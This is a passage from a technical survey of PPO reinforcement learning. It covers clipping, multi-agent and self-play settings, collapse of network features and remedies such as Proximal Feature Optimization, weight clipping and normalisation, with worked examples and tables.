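MAPPO's returns levelled off or fell late in training on some continuous control tasks. In a longer test on two of them, a version of MAPPO with separately tuned upper and lower clip limits still let some ratios fall very low. MARS matched or beat both alternatives in all eight groups of tasks, with ten seeds per task. On maze tasks that required coordinated exploration, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.49 for MAPPO and 0.34 for the SPO version. These results support pulling extreme ratios back but do not show that changing teammates caused the extremes, because single-agent PPO has the same weakness.

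### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the clip range in games with hidden information and measured *exploitability*, which is roughly how much an ideal opponent could gain against the trained policy (lower is better). The table shows the results for one game, a small version of Hex with hidden moves.

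| Clip range | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| 0.2 | 0.218 | 0.209 |

Most of the improvement came from narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1, and narrowing it from 0.05 to 0.02 made almost no difference. These results come from a competitive setting that Yu and colleagues did not test, and they agree with their advice to stay below 0.2.

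Small updates can still add up to a policy that is too predictable. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, PPO's policy became steadily less random without an entropy bonus, and a moderate bonus improved its play.

Competition can also prevent agents from converging, however small their updates are. In a version of the earlier two-number game where agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 wins, the equilibrium is at means of zero. If both agents take exact gradient steps of size η at the same time, they spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. Smaller steps only slow this growth. The distance doubles in about 139 steps with η = 0.1 and in about 13,900 with η = 0.01. If the agents took turns instead, the distance would stay bounded, but they would still circle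 the equilibrium without reaching it.

There is less evidence on KL safeguards for several learners. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) lists the KL stop as off by default in its PPO set-up, and Sun and colleagues left early stopping in teams to future work. The closest comparison comes from Kuba and colleagues, whose HATRPO method updates agents in turn with a hard KL limit for each. HATRPO outperformed HAPPO, which uses clipping instead, on almost all the multi-limb robot tasks. Kuba and colleagues credit the KL limit, which is closer to their theory, but HATRPO also chooses its steps differently, so the comparison does not isolate the limit's effect.

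## Collapse of the network's internal features

Clipping, KL penalties and early stopping all limit how much the policy's action probabilities change, but the layers that produce those probabilities can still deteriorate slightly with each update. After thousands of updates, the network may no longer distinguish one situation from another, and further training may not repair it. Moalla and colleagues studied this failure in PPO and argue that it also disables the clipping that should prevent it.

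### Feature rank, dead neurons and capacity loss

The *features* of a policy network are the outputs of its last hidden layer. A final layer turns them into action probabilities, so two states with identical features get identical probabilities. For a batch of N states and a layer of D units, the features form a table with N rows and D columns. *Feature rank* is roughly the number of independent directions that the rows use. Moalla and colleagues compute the table's singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the table lies along each direction, and take the smallest k for which

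(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_D²) > 0.99

If the singular values are 10, 3 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 9 and 0.25. The largest square makes up 91.5% of the total and the largest two make up 99.8%, so the rank is 2. If all 512 units in a layer rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the final layer in effect receives one number per state.

A *dead neuron* gives the same output for every state. The common ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input (the *pre-activation*) is negative for every state in the batch, its output and gradient are zero, so training on that batch cannot revive it. For tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Moalla and colleagues count a unit as dead if its output's standard deviation across the batch is below 0.001.

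*Capacity loss* measures how poorly a network learns something new. Moalla and colleagues take a saved copy of the network, train it for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error as the capacity loss. They restart Adam for this test so that the result reflects the network's weights and not the averages Adam kept from earlier training.

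### Collapse on Atari and MuJoCo

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames each, and on four MuJoCo robots for 5 million steps each, with both tanh and ReLU networks. They used standard settings, five seeds, a constant learning rate and no normalisation layers. To make the network's training data more non-stationary, they increased the number of epochs per update from 4 to 6 and 8 on Atari, and from 10 to 15 and 20 on MuJoCo. Widening the clip range instead did not speed up or delay collapse in a consistent order.

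Pre-activations grew on every task. The policy's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and unit type. Extra epochs accelerated both trends. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. PPO with the standard four epochs also collapsed on the game Phoenix when training ran for 200 million steps, so the extra epochs only made the collapse happen sooner.

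On Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed, so the critic did not cause the failure. In most environments, the critic's rank fell after the policy's performance did, probably because a failing policy finds fewer rewards. But on Gravitar, a game where rewards are rare, the critic's rank collapsed first.

On Atari, a collapsed policy assigns nearly the same action probabilities in every state, because nearly all the units in its last hidden layer are dead and its output depends almost entirely on the final layer's bias terms. These probabilities are close to uniform, so the policy has high entropy. Someone who monitors only entropy could therefore mistake a collapsed policy for one that is still exploring.

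Clipping failed badly around the collapse. Among samples with ratios below 1 − ε, the average ratio fell far below that limit. On MuJoCo, some ratios went towards zero and others towards infinity, so Moalla and colleagues capped the averages at 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to plot them. The researchers found no significant correlation between feature quality and the size of the violations while the features were still rich. A correlation appeared only when the features were very poor, which on Atari meant single-digit ranks.

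After the collapse, the ratios returned to the clip range because the policy had almost stopped changing. A collapsed policy can therefore have a normal clip fraction. PPO's objective also rose less and less on each batch, while capacity loss increased sharply, which explains why the policies did not recover.

### Two states that share one feature

Moalla and colleagues use a small example to show why poor features weaken clipping. A network has one live feature, with a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The policy chooses between a push and easing off, and

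probability of a push = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × feature))

where d is the difference between the final layer's weights for the two actions. At d = 0, the push has a probability of 0.5 in both states. The batch contains one push from each state, both with an advantage of 1, and ε is 0.1, so each sample loses its gradient at a probability of 0.55. The table assumes very small steps, so that no single step jumps past the limit.

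| d | Push in x | Push in y | Samples with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | both |
| 0.067 | 0.517 | 0.550 | only x from here on |
| 0.201 | 0.550 | 0.646 | neither |

The ratio in state y reaches its clipping limit first. The sample from x is still below its own limit, so it keeps raising d, which also makes the push more likely in y. The ratio in y ends at 1.29, although the nominal limit is 1.1. The condition in the gradient-alignment theorem holds automatically here because both gradients point the same way.

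Adding a third state with a feature of 0.2 would let the policy move even further, because that state's sample would keep its gradient until d reached about 1.0. The push in y would then have a probability of 0.95. The state that responds least to the weights therefore determines how far the policy moves in all the others. If x and y used separate features, each with its own weights, both probabilities would stop at 0.55.

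Features with opposite signs cause a different problem. If the value in y were −3, raising the push's probability in one state would lower it in the other. Because the response in y is stronger, the push's probability in x would settle at about 0.48, below where it started, despite the push's positive advantage there.

The example is extreme because it freezes the features and reduces them to one. It still shows that clipping implicitly assumes an update based on one state has little effect on the others. Even healthy real networks violate this assumption to some degree, since all samples share weights, but the violation becomes systematic as their features become parallel.

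### Proximal Feature Optimization and two other remedies

If poor features weaken the limit on the policy, limiting changes in the features might help. *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO) adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

L_PFO = batch average of ‖ z(s) − z_old(s) ‖²

Here z(s) is the list of pre-activations in the last hidden layer for state s, and z_old(s) is the same list under the policy that collected the batch. If two units move from 2 and −1 to 2.5 and −1.2, the penalty for that state is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Moalla and colleagues penalise pre-activations instead of outputs because a dead neuron's output passes back no gradient. They set the penalty's strength to the nearest power of ten that made it comparable in size to the clipped objective, and did not tune it further.

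Moalla and colleagues tested PFO and two other remedies on the tasks where the collapse was most severe, with 15 runs per task (three epoch settings with five seeds each). PFO reduced pre-activations, dead neurons, capacity loss and the largest violations of the clip range, and it raised feature rank. They found it the most consistent of the three remedies. No run with PFO collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame, and the best scores rose slightly, but they don't report a complete absence of collapse for any other task.

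PFO compares features only within an update, so pre-activations can still grow over thousands of updates, a weakness it shares with other penalties on distance from the previous policy. Features could therefore still collapse, more slowly, in a longer run, although PFO did reduce the problem in a 200-million-step test on Phoenix.

Another remedy was to have the policy and critic share all their layers except the last. This helped on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, even though it lowered the highest feature ranks. On Gravitar it made the features collapse completely, because the critic's rank collapses there and the policy now depended on the same layers. To check this explanation, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing layers then hurt performance.

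The remaining remedies changed Adam, either by resetting its running averages for each new batch or by setting its two decay rates equal. Both changes improved the features on Atari, reduced violations of the clip range, and sometimes improved scores. But they did not prevent collapse, and performance on Gravitar was poor.

### Growing weights and weight clipping

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* addresses the problem by limiting the size of the weights. After each gradient step, the method moves any weight outside a fixed range back to the nearest limit. This range is a multiple of the one from which the initial random weights were drawn. For a layer with 64 inputs, an initial range of ±1/√64 = ±0.125 and a multiplier of 2 would keep every weight between −0.25 and 0.25. Weight clipping is unrelated to PPO's clipping of the probability ratio.

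PPO with weight clipping kept improving on the MuJoCo tasks where ordinary PPO gradually collapsed (30 runs per method). Weight clipping also reduced the share of saturated tanh units, those with outputs beyond ±0.95. A tanh unit's gradient is 1 minus the square of its output, so a saturated unit's gradient is less than a tenth of its maximum and the unit learns very slowly.

The KL divergence per update rose as ordinary PPO deteriorated, but stayed small with weight clipping. It rose even though the program was lowering the learning rate towards zero, so a step of the same size in weight space must have been changing the policy more and more. Large weights are a plausible reason, because each layer's weights multiply changes in the previous layer's output.

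The paper proves that limiting the weights also limits how much an update can change the network's output, but this limit can be very loose in a network with several layers. The experiment is more informative than the proof because a method kept the policy change small without ever measuring it. This suggests that the rising KL was at least partly caused by what had happened to the weights.

### A shrinking Gaussian width

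A robot policy's updates can become too large even when its network loses no features. If an update leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, the KL divergence for one motor is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ², so the same shift causes four times the divergence when σ is half as large. The table shows a mean shift of 0.1, with the probability ratios for torques one standard deviation above and below the old mean.

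| σ | KL divergence | Ratio one σ above | Ratio one σ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.22 |

At σ = 1, both ratios are well inside a clip range of 0.2. At σ = 0.1, a single gradient step that shifts the mean by 0.1 moves both ratios far outside that range, and clipping cannot shorten that step.

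Grieco and colleagues proved that the gradient grows as σ shrinks, so the shift may grow too. If the shift grows in proportion to 1/σ under plain gradient descent, the divergence grows as 1/σ⁴, and halving σ multiplies it by 16. Adam mostly cancels the growth in the gradient if σ shrinks gradually, so halving σ then multiplies the divergence by about 4.

A narrow distribution also makes the objective harder to optimise. Grieco and colleagues show that as σ approaches zero, nearly all of the objective's curvature lies in at most n × N directions, where n is the number of motors and N is the minibatch size. Their simulated ant has eight motors, so with minibatches of 128 the limit is 1,024 directions, in a policy network of about 96,500 weights. A learning rate low enough for these steep directions makes progress slow in the others.

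Width accounted for most of the damage in the ant experiments, but the same paper contains evidence of another factor. Grieco and colleagues also ran a robot-arm test in which they repeatedly reset σ. At a width of 1, their fitted curves gave the objective a sharpness of 2.8 in the first cycle and 25 in the tenth, and the gradient roughly doubled. Since the width was the same, something else in the network or task must have changed. They acknowledge additional factors that their model does not explain, and decaying features are one possibility.

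### Which failure comes first

Moalla and colleagues argue that poor features make clipping ineffective, and that the resulting large policy changes damage the features further. They limit this claim mainly to the period around collapse. For that period, the evidence that poor features stop clipping from limiting policy changes is fairly strong. The two-state example shows how this can happen, the worst violations of the limit coincide with the poorest features, and remedies aimed at the features also reduced the violations.

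PFO is a less clean test than it seems. If the final layer's weights stay the same, two versions of a network with similar pre-activations give similar action probabilities. Penalizing feature changes therefore also indirectly penalizes policy changes, so PFO may have worked partly by restoring the limit that PPO's clipping failed to enforce. Weight clipping has the same ambiguity.

There is weaker evidence that features decay faster when the limit on policy updates fails. Extra epochs accelerated the decay, but they also change other things, including how closely the network fits each batch. If loose limits were the main cause, a wider clip range should have consistently made the collapse happen earlier, but it did not. This result is not decisive, because the clip range controls the actual policy change poorly.

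Large updates can also stall training while the network can still learn, as in the plateaus Beukman and colleagues studied. A better test of causation would enforce a hard KL limit on every update and check whether feature rank still falls. If rank still fell, keeping policy changes small would not be enough to protect the features.

### Later challenges and normalisation layers

Moalla and colleagues reproduced the collapse with modified scripts from CleanRL, a separate PPO library, to rule out a bug in their own code. Their networks were small and had no normalisation layers, so it remained unclear whether the results would hold for more modern designs.

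*Mind the Phase*, published in September 2026, casts doubt on feature rank as a general measure of a network's health. It compared plain networks with SimBa, a design that adds input normalisation, layer normalisation and connections that skip layers. Doubling the epochs from 5 to 10 raised feature rank in every configuration, by about 25% for SimBa, without improving the gait reward. Moalla and colleagues had found that extra epochs lowered the rank. The table gives the range of average feature ranks across five network sizes.

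| Task | Plain networks | SimBa | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, flat ground | 35–49 | 61–75 | higher with SimBa |
| ANYmal-D, flat ground | 36–49 | 52–72 | higher with SimBa |
| H1, flat ground | 34–45 | 60–73 | higher with SimBa |
| ANYmal-D, rough ground | 55–62 | 49–73 | overlapping |
| H1, rough ground | 42–47 | 26–43 | overlapping |
| Spot, version for the real robot | 19–23 | 11–13 | overlapping |

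On the last two tasks, SimBa earned similar rewards with features of equal or lower rank. A moderately low rank therefore does not indicate that training is failing, nor does a rising rank prove that it is going well. These results are compatible with the finding that single-digit ranks accompany collapse on Atari. The robot runs also had more protection against collapse, with about 98,000 time steps per update and a learning rate adjusted using the KL divergence. SimBa differs from the plain networks in several ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

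*Batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's signal using the average and spread over a group of samples, can itself break PPO's limit on policy updates. It uses the current minibatch during gradient steps, but normally uses running averages from earlier batches during data collection, so the same weights give different action probabilities in the two phases. Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) found in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* that this mismatch grew as the policy improved, and that performance then suddenly collapsed.

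Suppose a push has a probability of 0.5 during data collection but 0.45 during training, so its ratio starts at 0.9 instead of 1. If the gap of 0.05 persists, the training ratio reaches 1.2 only when the probability during data collection has risen to 0.65. The true ratio is then 1.3, so the effective clip range has widened from 0.2 to 0.3. Checking that all ratios equal 1 before the first gradient step would reveal the mismatch.

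Mohamad and colleagues fixed the mismatch caused by batch normalisation by using its running averages in the last part of each update, so that PPO optimises the policy that will collect the next batch. This stabilised training wherever batch normalisation had caused instability, in tests on Procgen and Atari games and two image-search tasks. Layer normalisation avoids the mismatch because it uses only the current sample.

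Layer normalisation alone does not always prevent performance from falling when data is reused heavily, though the recent evidence comes from algorithms that reuse old experience, not from PPO. *R2R2* (2026) tested a layer-normalised version of one such algorithm, TD7, with 20 gradient steps per time step. Its average score fell to 0.88, below its score with one gradient step. Adding a loss that reduces redundancy among the features raised the score to 1.10.

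Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic on three simulated robots with noisy sensors. Periodically resetting the networks worked better without layer normalisation at every level of sensor noise, but worked better with it when the noise affected the actions instead. In the hardest settings, the main failure was that the critic's value estimates diverged, and gradual plasticity loss mattered less. PPO trains its critic differently, so these results may not apply to it.
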